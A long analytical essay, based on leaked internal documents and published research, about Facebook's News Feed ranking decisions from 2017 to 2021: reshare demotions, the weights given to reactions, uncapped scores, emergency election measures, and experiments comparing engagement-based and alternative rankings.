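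Facebook's wider defence was that it had not caused political division. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021, the company argued that polarization in the United States had begun decades before social media, and that it had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. The company conceded that users were now more likely to come across a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, because the ranking favoured relatives. The company's arguments are reasonable ones against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. But the memo does not address the narrower point the researchers had reported in April 2019, that the ranking rewarded parties and publishers for being more negative.

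Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. By then the team had already identified a cause and proposed a remedy.

### Deep reshares and downstream MSI

In April 2019 a data scientist at Facebook defined a deep reshare as one whose viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Other teams called anything two or more reshares from the original "depth 2+". Suppose Ana posts a rumour, her friend Ben reshares it, his friend Carla reshares Ben's post, and Carla's friend Dev sees it. If neither Carla nor Dev is a friend or follower of Ana, both saw a deep reshare under the first definition. Only Dev saw one at depth 2+, because the post had been reshared just once when it reached Carla.

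The data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, because harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) made public a leaked internal study that supports the idea. According to the study's figures, as quoted by Social Media Today, 38% of the views of link posts with misinformation came after two reshares, as did 65% of the views of photos with misinformation, but only about 20% of the views of content from Facebook pages. The comparison is imperfect, because pages are only one source of harmless posts, but it suggests that limiting deep reshares would affect misinformation much more than it would affect the average publisher.

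The redesigned ranking pushed in the opposite direction. When it scored a post for Ben, it counted the responses expected from Ben and added a term for the shares and comments expected further along the chain if he passed the post on. Staff called this second term downstream MSI. In simplified form the score was

V = d × (U + g × D)

U is the interaction expected from the viewer, D is the interaction expected downstream, and g is the weight of the downstream term. As before, d is the demotion factor.

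Suppose, with invented numbers, that for Ben a friend's photo has U = 1.2 and D = 0.1, and the rumour has U = 0.9 and D = 0.8. If g is 1, the photo scores 1.3 and the rumour 1.7, so Ben sees the rumour first even though he is more likely to respond to the photo. If g is 0, the photo scores 1.2 and the rumour 0.9, so he sees the photo first. The feed then no longer promotes a post to Ben because of what people he may not know will do with it, though anyone can still share it.

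Like Sparing Sharing, the 2017 proposal to reduce the influence of hyperactive users, the remedy acts on how a post spreads. It also requires no judgement about whether the post is true, so it can work on false posts that no classifier has flagged.

### The decisions of 2020

Early tests showed that lowering the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020, and Cameron and colleagues list the launch announcement among the leaked ranking documents. Facebook also made changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. This counts as "adopted in part" on the leverage scale.

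Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then took Zuckerberg a proposal to extend the change to other content and countries. He refused, at least for the time being. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," Stepanov wrote in an April 2020 memo to colleagues. He was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* reports how much MSI the company expected to lose or defines "material". The condition also worked against the proposal, because the change was meant to stop rewarding a kind of interaction that the metric counted as a success. If the change worked, MSI would probably fall. Guardrail metrics normally protect something the company values for its own sake, such as revenue or the number of users, but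 this guardrail was the measure that the integrity team believed was faulty.

By 2020 the metric's commercial value was also in some doubt. Metz reports that Facebook's ranking team concluded early in 2019 that optimizing for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". In December 2019 a researcher wrote, in a document quoted by CBS News, that many things that generate engagement "leave users divided and depressed". So staff had questioned both of the original reasons for MSI before Zuckerberg made it the test for Stepanov's proposal.

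Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who left in 2020, called the memo a "perfect, straightforward example" of a conflict between growth and safety. The company replied that it did not profit at the expense of people's safety, and pointed to the $13 billion it had spent on safety and the 40,000 people it had working on it. Facebook could spend that much on safety and still apply Zuckerberg's condition.

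### Pages that recycled viral posts

Integrity staff also brought Zuckerberg a plan to demote pages that practised "manufactured virality". These pages copy posts that have already gone viral elsewhere to build a large audience, and often then turn to misinformation or scams. Time dates the presentation to April 2020, although the doctored video of Nancy Pelosi that the team used as an example was from May 2019. The presentation was probably part of the briefing Stepanov described, since the month, audience and subject are the same.

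The team had found that these pages accounted for 64% of misinformation views on pages but only 19% of all page views. This made a view of one of them about seven and a half times as likely to be a view of misinformation as a view of any other page. The presenters said that demoting these pages would not reduce how often people opened Facebook or how many likes they gave to other posts. The practice already broke Facebook's rules, which the company enforced inconsistently. Researchers raised the one commercial doubt elsewhere, noting that a crackdown might reduce MSI.

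After the meeting, the team wrote that it was "deprioritizing" the plan in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, the Facebook spokesman, told Time that researchers had pursued the idea, that initial results "didn't demonstrate a significant impact", and that they had been free to keep exploring it. His defence has some merit, because the presenters themselves had said that they needed more research to establish the benefit. The 64% shows only where misinformation was, not how much of it would disappear if Facebook demoted the pages, since users might have seen the same false posts from someone else.

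The two proposals met different objections. The downstream change had test results, but Zuckerberg would not accept its likely drawbacks. The pages plan had only small expected drawbacks, but his feedback led the team to set it aside before it had results to prove a benefit. In the same meeting he approved several other suggestions, including "personalized demotions", which lower a type of post for users whose own feedback suggests they dislike it. That change fits the company's preference, since 2018, for "individual value" over "societal good". The pages plan counts as "refused" because Time reports no launch. In August 2021, a Facebook report showed that pages sharing unoriginal viral content were still among the most popular on the platform.

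### A test for countries in crisis

The downstream change had better prospects in places where Facebook feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* announces a one-month test by a team working on societal violence, covering most of the countries the company classed as most at risk but excluding the United States. The announcement is dated March 6, with no year. It describes the civic and health change as already launched, which points to 2020 or 2021, so the test may have come before or after Zuckerberg's refusal.

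The team wanted to compare three measures. One slowed posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, another demoted posts at a reshare depth of 2 or more, and the third removed the downstream term for all content. The test covered 4% of users, with 3% divided among the three measures and 1% as a control group. The team described the measures as meant for crises, so any launch would be temporary.

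The team preferred measures that ignored what a post was about, because many at-risk countries had few fact-checkers and the classifier missed many civic posts there. In spring 2020, Facebook removed the downstream term only from posts that the classifier had caught, so this partial adoption was weakest in those countries. The team also thought that changing how posts spread was easier to defend than judging individual posts.

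When a colleague asked whether the evidence on reshare depth came only from the United States, a team member replied that Facebook had already introduced depth demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and that they had been effective against inflammatory content. So the April 2019 proposal on deep reshares had led to launches, but in countries far from the parties and publishers whose complaints its author had cited. Facebook also did not set its priorities by danger alone. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, staff planning election protection at the end of 2019 put Brazil, India and the United States in the top tier, which received war rooms and continuous monitoring.

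### The change for political posts in August 2021

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was "gradually expanding some tests" in which the ranking gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

Integrity staff had been making that argument since 2018, so the outcome is both "delayed" and "adopted in part". But it is hard to credit their research with ending the delay, because user surveys had prompted a broader effort to show people less politics, and Facebook was facing criticism over how protesters had used it before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The company later changed its treatment of political content several more times.

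### An objection from inside the company

The departing employee who had criticised Public Policy's vetoes cared about misinformation but disliked the downstream change. On December 11, 2020, the employee posted a second memo, *On De-Amplification*, which is in the same leaked Facebook file. "De-amplification" was the internal name for lowering g, the weight on the downstream term. The employee argued that it was an inefficient way to reduce harm.

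The argument starts from the goal of raising engagement while lowering prevalence, with a number, β, setting the trade-off between them. If that is the company's goal, it should not matter whether a post's engagement comes from the viewer or from people further down the reshare chain. Two hypothetical posts, each expected to bring 10 points of engagement in total, show the problem.

| | First post | Second post |
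|---|---|---|
| Expected from the viewer | 8 | 4 |
| Expected downstream | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that it is misinformation | 10% | 2% |
| Score with the downstream term halved | 9 | 7 |
| Score with a direct penalty (β = 20) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 |

Halving the downstream term ranks the first post higher, even though it brings no more engagement and is five times as likely to be false. The direct penalty ranks the safer post higher. In general, for any given level of engagement, penalizing the downstream term leaves more misinformation in the feed than a well-targeted penalty on misinformation would.

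The employee also thought the downstream term already contained a correction. If Facebook expects to demote a false post in the feeds of Ben's friends, it should predict that they will interact with the post less, which should lower the post's score for Ben. The employee admitted that this probably didn't work perfectly, but wanted staff to measure the error and fix the predictions. The employee didn't think a blanket penalty was justified just because heavily reshared posts were worse on average. If the classifiers were accurate, they would already be demoting the bad posts, and the penalty would mostly hit the good ones that remained.

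In the employee's view, the penalty also gave teams an incentive to work around it, because the clickbait it suppressed still improved A/B test results. Teams can do this without intending to, since their job is to look for changes that raise the metric.

The employee guessed that Facebook used an inefficient tool because staff wanted stronger demotions of harmful content but found it difficult to get approval for them. On this account, staff instead started projects that were nominally about what users valued, then chose which ones to launch mainly by how much they reduced harmful content. If that is right, the vetting that began in 2017 had pushed integrity staff towards indirect methods that reduced engagement more for the same benefit, and executives were judging proposals by a loss of engagement that their own approval process had increased.

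Colleagues mostly accepted the logic but disputed its main assumption. One replied that Facebook's detection of misinformation was in many cases "awful", so just strengthening the demotions was not an option. In the table, the direct penalty works because the system can distinguish a 10% risk from a 2% risk. If it can't, and if much-reshared posts are false more often, the downstream term is one of the few useful signals available. The employee's case is therefore strongest for English-language posts in the United States, where detection was better, and weakest in the countries of the "Big Levers" test. Another colleague, who had worked on de-amplification, called it a compromise between the possible and the ideal, and hoped its results would lead the company to consider bolder changes to how it ranked civic content.

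### An experiment without reshares

Outside researchers later tested a more drastic change, described in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). During the 2020 US election campaign, they worked with Meta to remove every reshared post from the feeds of a random group of consenting users for three months, while a control group kept its normal feed. This was a large intervention because reshares make up more than a quarter of the posts that Facebook users see, according to the paper.

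Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Such content made up only 2.6% of feeds on average, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Political news fell by more than half. Participants clicked and reacted less, and they knew less about the news. The researchers detected no significant change in political polarization or any other political attitude they measured. In a related experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, participants saw about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, and their attitudes did not measurably change either.

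The 30.6% fall supports the integrity team's claim that reshares bring a lot of low-quality content into people's feeds. The larger fall in political news supports the case against de-amplification, since a measure that ignores content also removes plenty of good material. Guess noted that trustworthy sources are more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones. The experiment did not test a limit on deep reshares alone, which would probably have been better targeted, given how much misinformation Facebook's own study found beyond the second reshare.

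It also gives a rough idea of how much removing reshares reduces time on Facebook. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States, while the group without reshares spent 64% more. The group without reshares therefore spent about 5% less time than the control group. Stepanov's proposal would have left every reshare available and changed only the reward for expected interactions down the chain, so its effect on time would presumably have been smaller. However, Zuckerberg's condition concerned MSI rather than time, and MSI gave points directly for resharing.

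The result on polarization is good evidence that a few months without reshares do not change the politics of American adults during an election campaign. It is weaker evidence about the refused proposals. Only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and they were unusually heavy users. Facebook had removed the downstream term for civic and health posts that spring, so the control group's feed probably already included part of the proposed change. The company also had emergency measures in force around election day. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

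The proposals were also meant to reduce misinformation everywhere and inflammatory posts in countries close to violence, but the experiment did not take place in Ethiopia or Sri Lanka. It also could not test what the Polish and Spanish parties had described. Removing reshares from a small random group of feeds gives a party no reason to change its posts, because nearly all of its audience still sees the old ranking. To find out whether parties and publishers would have become less negative, Facebook would have had to change the ranking for a whole country and study what they posted.

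## The long effort to stop rewarding angry reactions, 2017–2020

In September 2020 Facebook stopped giving posts any credit for angry reactions. An employee had warned about them three years earlier, and staff had proposed changes at least twice in 2019. Facebook's own data showed no loss of user activity after the change, which makes the delay harder to explain than the refusals over reshares.

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the leaked files to trace how the company weighted them. From 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and showed that a post had made a stronger impression. It also tended to give new features high weights so that people would adopt them.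 In public it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

Before the 2018 redesign of News Feed, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. The employee thought it might also let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that it was possible.

The employee had a good guess but no data. A former integrity worker warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that many of the leaked posts are off-the-cuff remarks by people with no part in the decision. Still, Facebook could have checked the guess. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested its new points system three times before launch, at various strengths, but changing the strength of the whole system doesn't show whether angry and love reactions have different effects.

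### The evidence and the refusals of 2019

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims, including anti-vaccine content. They also found that political figures were exploiting the reaction. Some users were probably clicking the angry face to complain about a post, as Zuckerberg had recommended in a public reply to a user, but clicking it made Facebook show people more posts like that one.

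In April 2019 the company began demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus could not establish where the demotion applied or what it achieved. By July, staff were circulating a proposal to count several types of reaction as one like each, or not at all. A version from late 2019 would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes each because they were safer. Its supporters argued that new weights were easy to introduce and raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments.

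The plan required senior managers to accept that different emotions could have different values. They did not, and the worldwide launch was stopped at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". The idea came up again in a debate about content that might undermine democratic norms, and another employee suggested removing the angry button altogether, but the weights stayed as they were. Both outcomes count as "refused" on the leverage scale. The published accounts don't name the people who decided or give an estimate of how much the change would reduce engagement.

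In the recorded objection to judging emotions, staff pointed out that anger is a "core human emotion" and that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. An accurate report of a police killing will also attract angry reactions, and the finding about misinformation was only a correlation. Reactions also mean different things in different places. According to a December 2019 note quoted by Metz, people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

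These are good reasons not to punish posts for making people angry, but weaker reasons to keep rewarding them for it. If angry reactions counted for nothing, a post would still earn points for its likes, comments and reshares. Facebook had also already made a judgement about emotions when it decided that a strong one was worth several likes.

### What changed in 2020

New research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook first cut the weight of each reaction to 1.5 likes in 2020. In September of that year, it approved a weight of zero for "angry" and raised "love" to two likes. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes and were a common way to game the ranking.

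Merrill and Oremus present the user research as the evidence that settled the matter. It probably succeeded because it avoided the earlier objection. Facebook had justified its points for meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a measure of what people valued, so it made little sense to award them for a reaction people disliked receiving. Facebook could accept that argument without deciding whether anger was good for society.

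Staff at other companies also know of this method. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms. The paper notes that surveys can make a demotion more legitimate, and that a team can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that supports a controversial change. The departing Facebook employee who criticised de-amplification in December 2020 suspected colleagues of doing something similar.

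The change also had an advantage over the proposal on reshares, which Zuckerberg would not extend if it caused a material loss of MSI. The September plan changed the MSI metric so that an angry reaction was worth zero points, which meant that a drop in angry reactions could not lower MSI.

The research on users was only one influence. A planning note from July 2020 records that staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", and then chose 0. The US election was also approaching. The documents show what staff proposed and what Facebook changed, but not how much each consideration mattered to whoever approved the changes.

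After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these reductions. Since Facebook changed several weights at about the same time, the zero for "angry" may not account for all of the improvement. Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever confirmed in 2021 that the weight was still zero and said the company was working to reduce content that creates negative experiences. The outcome counts as "delayed" because the change came about 17 months after researchers began to gather evidence in 2019 and almost three years after the first warning.

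### Is the story overstated?

Every emoji reaction had the same weight until September 2020, but Techdirt argued that the Post's headline would lead readers to think Facebook had valued anger five times as highly as happiness. In the invented example below, three posts differ only in their reactions. The first gets 135 likes, the second gets 100 likes and 20 "love" reactions, and the third gets 100 likes and 20 "angry" reactions.

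| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | 135 likes | 100 likes, 20 "love" | 100 likes, 20 "angry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 135 | 200 | 200 |
| 2018–2019 | 4 | 4 | 135 | 180 | 180 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 135 | 130 | 130 |
| After September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 135 | 140 | 100 |

Techdirt is right that Facebook never ranked anger above love. The formula favoured posts that provoked any strong reaction over posts that people merely liked. But in its suggested rewrite, Techdirt wrongly says that Facebook cut only the "angry" reaction to the value of four likes in 2018, which makes the company look quicker to single out anger than it was.

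Angry reactions were also rare. Users left 429 million a week, according to a 2020 document, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At the original weights, angry reactions would have contributed less than 2% of the points from the three buttons combined. If they had been spread evenly over all posts, their weight would hardly have mattered.

Angry reactions were more common on some pages than on others. Pew Research Center found that "angry" made up 2% of reactions to posts by members of Congress before the 2016 election and 6% from then until the end of 2017. Confrontational posts were more likely to attract it. On Facebook as a whole in 2020, "angry" made up at most 0.6% of reactions including likes, and less than 4% excluding them. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but by either count "angry" made up a larger share of reactions to lawmakers' posts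 after the election than of reactions across Facebook. A 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab found that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many news publishers' pages.

So the weight given to angry reactions had little effect on the average post but a considerable effect on political ones. Pew's figures also count against the strongest version of the Post's story, because angry reactions to lawmakers tripled before the 2018 redesign, when American politics had become more heated and users were still getting used to the new buttons. Facebook's formula rewarded anger, but that anger also had other causes.

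Techdirt also complained that the Post had buried how quickly Facebook noticed the problem. Facebook did notice fairly quickly, but took much longer to act. Oremus replied that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions, made for business reasons, become the status quo. The refusals of 2019 fit that description. Staff who wanted to change the weights had to justify treating emotions differently, even though Facebook had chosen the original weight of five likes based only on a theory about effort.

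### Scores without a ceiling

The weights also put no upper limit on a post's score, as a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Because a demotion reduced every score by the same proportion, those few could still outrank average posts after being demoted.

Suppose the other posts competing for the top of a user's feed score 300. The first row below shows an ordinary post, and the second shows a post that the ranking has amplified 300 times, in line with the October 2019 report on failed demotions.

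| Original score | After a 50% demotion | After a 90% demotion | Cut needed to fall to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 40 | 25% |
| 120,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 99.75% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 99.99997% |

Either demotion pushes the ordinary post below its rivals, but the other two posts stay at the top in both cases. In general, a post with score V falls below rivals with score R only if the demotion factor is smaller than R/V. An integrity team that sets one factor for a whole category of harmful posts will therefore stop the ones that few people would have seen anyway and miss the ones that are spreading fastest.

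A cap on scores would fix much of this. If no score could exceed 1,000, a 90% demotion would bring even the highest-scoring post down to 100. Lower weights also help. The angry reaction was a small example of a wider problem. Live video could receive a weight of up to 600, which according to one document had helped cause "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos".

The employee who wrote the October 2019 report told colleagues, "I worry that Feed is becoming an arms race," Bloomberg reported. Some teams were writing code to promote posts that attracted reactions while others wrote code to hold back many of the same posts. In that situation, an integrity team can win approval for a demotion and still barely change what users see. A company can also count the demotion as a safety measure without checking where the posts end up in the feed.

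Demotions can also fail because of bugs. In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in News Feed. They traced it to a ranking failure that had exposed as much as half of all views to potential "integrity risks" over six months, according to Heath's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*. Those views may have lacked the usual protection, but they were not necessarily views of harmful content. Meta still relies on demotions, and its *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) explains that the reduction can vary with how often the person posting has broken the rules and how confident the company is.

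### Do engagement and quality conflict?

Facebook detected no drop in activity after it set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Executives could still reasonably fear that larger changes would reduce activity, because ranking by engagement does keep people on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public evidence. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

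Those experiments compare a chronological feed with the companies' full ranking systems, which already include measures of quality, so they don't show that ranking purely by engagement would do best. Two other experiments come closer to testing that, and the results of both changed over time.

Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users it called the minimal integrity holdout. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube tried the reverse, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

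Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change based on experiments that last only one or two weeks. YouTube's change would have failed such a test if the company had insisted on no loss of watch time. Facebook's quality terms would have appeared to reduce activity slightly but steadily. An integrity team that is overruled because of a two-week A/B test may therefore be right about the company's commercial interest as well as about the harm.

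Ranking for quality may not always benefit a platform in the long run. The largest effect in Facebook's holdout came from disabling the terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. Users notice when a clickbait link disappoints them, and may open the app less often as a result. But a false political story that confirms what its readers believe might never disappoint them. Many workshop participants thought that quality measures improve retention, meaning how reliably users come back, but much of their evidence is private.

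Asking users is another way to test whether engagement is a good guide to what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from.

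The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of difference relative to the normal spread of the ratings. Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 higher. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter had no angry button, so the results suggest a limit to what Facebook could achieve by changing the weight of an emoji. People can express anger just as well through replies and reposts, and Facebook gave long comments far more points than any reaction.

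Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want reduces some of the harm that integrity teams worry about but may add to people's isolation from their opponents. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, so a platform with thousands might do better.

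Facebook had evidence that asking users could help. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts partly by its prediction of whether users would find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another test used a model trained on much clearer signs of dislike than an angry face, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and users rated the posts they saw as more worthwhile.

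The largest recent test of alternative rankings used a browser extension, so it did not need the platforms' permission. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave the extension to 9,386 people, and it ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. One group kept the normal ranking, and the other five each got a different alternative, such as promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, or adding news from credible sources.

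Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and this one only just met the usual standard of statistical significance, so alone it would be fairly weak evidence. It is more convincing because a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), which demoted posts expressing partisan hostility, had found a change of 2.1 points. A 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues moved X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no effect on this kind of hostility, so changing what the ranking promotes may matter more than turning it off.

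Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized the time people spent on the site, none of these changes should have increased it. At least one large company, then, apparently had a feed that was both more divisive and less engaging than it could have been. However, Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their browsing on phones.

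On Facebook, four of the five alternative versions appeared to reduce active time. Across the three platforms, participants assigned to an alternative version also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from the versions that added news or showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without a significant decline in users' experience. Of the five, it is the closest to what Facebook's integrity staff had been asking for.

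## Emergency ranking changes and the end of Facebook's civic team, 2020–2021

In autumn 2020, Facebook made many of the ranking changes its integrity staff had been asking for, but only as emergency measures for the US presidential election. Starting in December, it withdrew more than half of them, and in the same weeks it broke up the team that had designed them.

The most detailed account is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by investigators for the House committee on the attack. The committee never published the 122-page draft, but the Washington Post obtained it and posted it online, according to Daily Maverick's *Social media firms bent rules to favour Trump*. The investigators used internal records that Facebook gave the committee, so the draft's dates are fairly reliable. Its account of people's motives relies more on former employees, several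 of whom had left in frustration.

### What the civic team prepared

Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity under Guy Rosen, had the team prepare 63 break-glass measures. Some limited the growth of groups, and others changed how the feed ranked posts. One employee called "probable violating demotions" the best tool Facebook had found for reducing the prevalence of hate speech. If a classifier gave a post a probability p of breaking the rules, the ranking multiplied the post's score by

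d = 1 − p

A post with a 10% chance of being hate speech therefore lost 10% of its score.

The measure was useful because Facebook's classifiers were weak. At the setting Facebook used for automatic enforcement, 95% of the posts they flagged were hate speech, but they found only about 1% of the hate speech on the platform. At a setting loose enough to find 10%, fewer than 25% of the flagged posts would have been hateful. For every 1,000 hateful posts on the platform, that setting would flag 100, along with more than 300 harmless posts. Facebook could hardly delete everything flagged, but it could show those posts to somewhat fewer people.

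Zuckerberg limited the strength of this demotion in April 2020 because of its effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI), the same concern that led him to refuse a wider change to the reward for reshares. When a data scientist raised the measure again that September, John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, was supportive but thought it would mean "relitigating a prior decision". Zuckerberg eventually allowed integrity staff to use the demotion at full strength, but only in an emergency and only if they agreed to give it up later.

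The team could recommend measures but not switch them on. Executives made those decisions, and the committee's staff reported, citing an interview with a former employee, that Public Policy had final approval over the team's work. These were some of the measures and their dates:

| Measure | Started in 2020 | Stopped in 2020 | After January 6, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote probable hate speech and incitement | October 20–29 | December 3 | Restarted, stopped January 25 |
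| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | October 9 | December 10 | No restart listed |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted false stories | November 5 | December 3 | Ran January 14–29 |
| Promote high-quality news and demote low-quality news | November 7 | December 10 | Ran January 13–February 16 |
| Demote political videos from low-quality news pages | October 12 | Never | Still running |
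| Stop recommending political groups | October 20 | Never | Still running |

Facebook's figures on results are patchy. According to one slide, demoting repeat offenders cut views of misinformation in groups by roughly 42%, particularly in political groups. However, Facebook's standard measure, prevalence (the share of views that went to misinformation), stayed flat in groups, so views of other group posts must have fallen too. Facebook also removed extra promotion for posts from groups it considered too risky to recommend, which reduced views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4%.

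### The news-quality boost

A few days after the vote, employees showed Zuckerberg that false stories about the election were going viral. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ), a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally had little effect on the feed. Publishers with low scores produced as much as 70% of the content from pages that sought to discredit the election.

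Zuckerberg had delayed the change in October because he worried about changing which news sources people saw just before they voted, but now he approved it. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that CNN, NPR and the New York Times became much more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible. The reporters work for the New York Times, one of the publishers that gained visibility.

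At a staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". Hegeman said that Facebook would study the results even if it withdrew the changes. He had wanted to keep at least one other measure, which slowed links to unfamiliar websites, but Facebook dropped that too.

Rosen's answer explains why the boost ended when it did, but not why Facebook ruled out a permanent version. Roose and colleagues noted that its effect on time spent was unclear. Some employees later said Facebook withdrew the emergency measures because of its interest in growth, but politics is an equally good explanation. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who left in December 2020, told the committee's staff that after a speech by Zuckerberg on free expression, managers told employees to avoid words such as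 "trust" and "quality". Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to rely on what users said they valued, because judging publishers would anger Breitbart and its political allies. A permanent NEQ boost would have required Facebook to judge publishers. The outcome counts as "delayed" and "temporary" on the leverage scale.

### Off in December, on again in January

By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and the company set December 8 as the target date for ending the emergency. By the committee staff's count, it ended at least 34 of its 63 emergency measures after that date. The Philadelphia Inquirer, working from Haugen's documents rather than the full list the committee received, reported that at most 22 were rolled back at some point.

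Facebook had a reasonable argument for ending the emergency measures. It told the committee that they wrongly demoted or removed a lot of legitimate content, which it had accepted only temporarily. But it had also been warned that the danger was not over. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until the Georgia runoff on January 5, which would decide control of the Senate. Executives decided that a state election did not qualify. When staff mistakenly switched off three measures too early, the company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

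Meanwhile, groups claiming that Democrats had stolen the election were multiplying. The first "Stop the Steal" group gained more than 360,000 members in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the many posts attacking the election's legitimacy. According to Chakrabarti, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". This account is one side of a bitter dispute, but Brian Fishman, who led the company's work on dangerous organisations, also recalled no follow-up before January 6.

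Better ranking alone might not have stopped these groups, since they grew mainly through invitations, 30% of which came from about 0.3% of members. In October, Facebook had limited each user to 100 group invitations a day, but the company removed this limit on December 16 because it slowed growth. A later assessment found that lower limits cut accepted invitations by 16–29% and new memberships by 3–5%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the assessors cared about most. But an average over all groups can easily hide a large effect on a few dangerous ones, and the assessors also noted that the limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to Stop the Steal on November 4.

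After rioters broke into the Capitol, Facebook restarted many of the measures. The dates in the committee's records suggest that its failure was switching off several of its strongest break-glass tools about a month before the attack, after using them in October and November. Fortune (2021) gave a different account, reporting that Haugen's documents suggested the company had not used its most powerful tools until the violence began.

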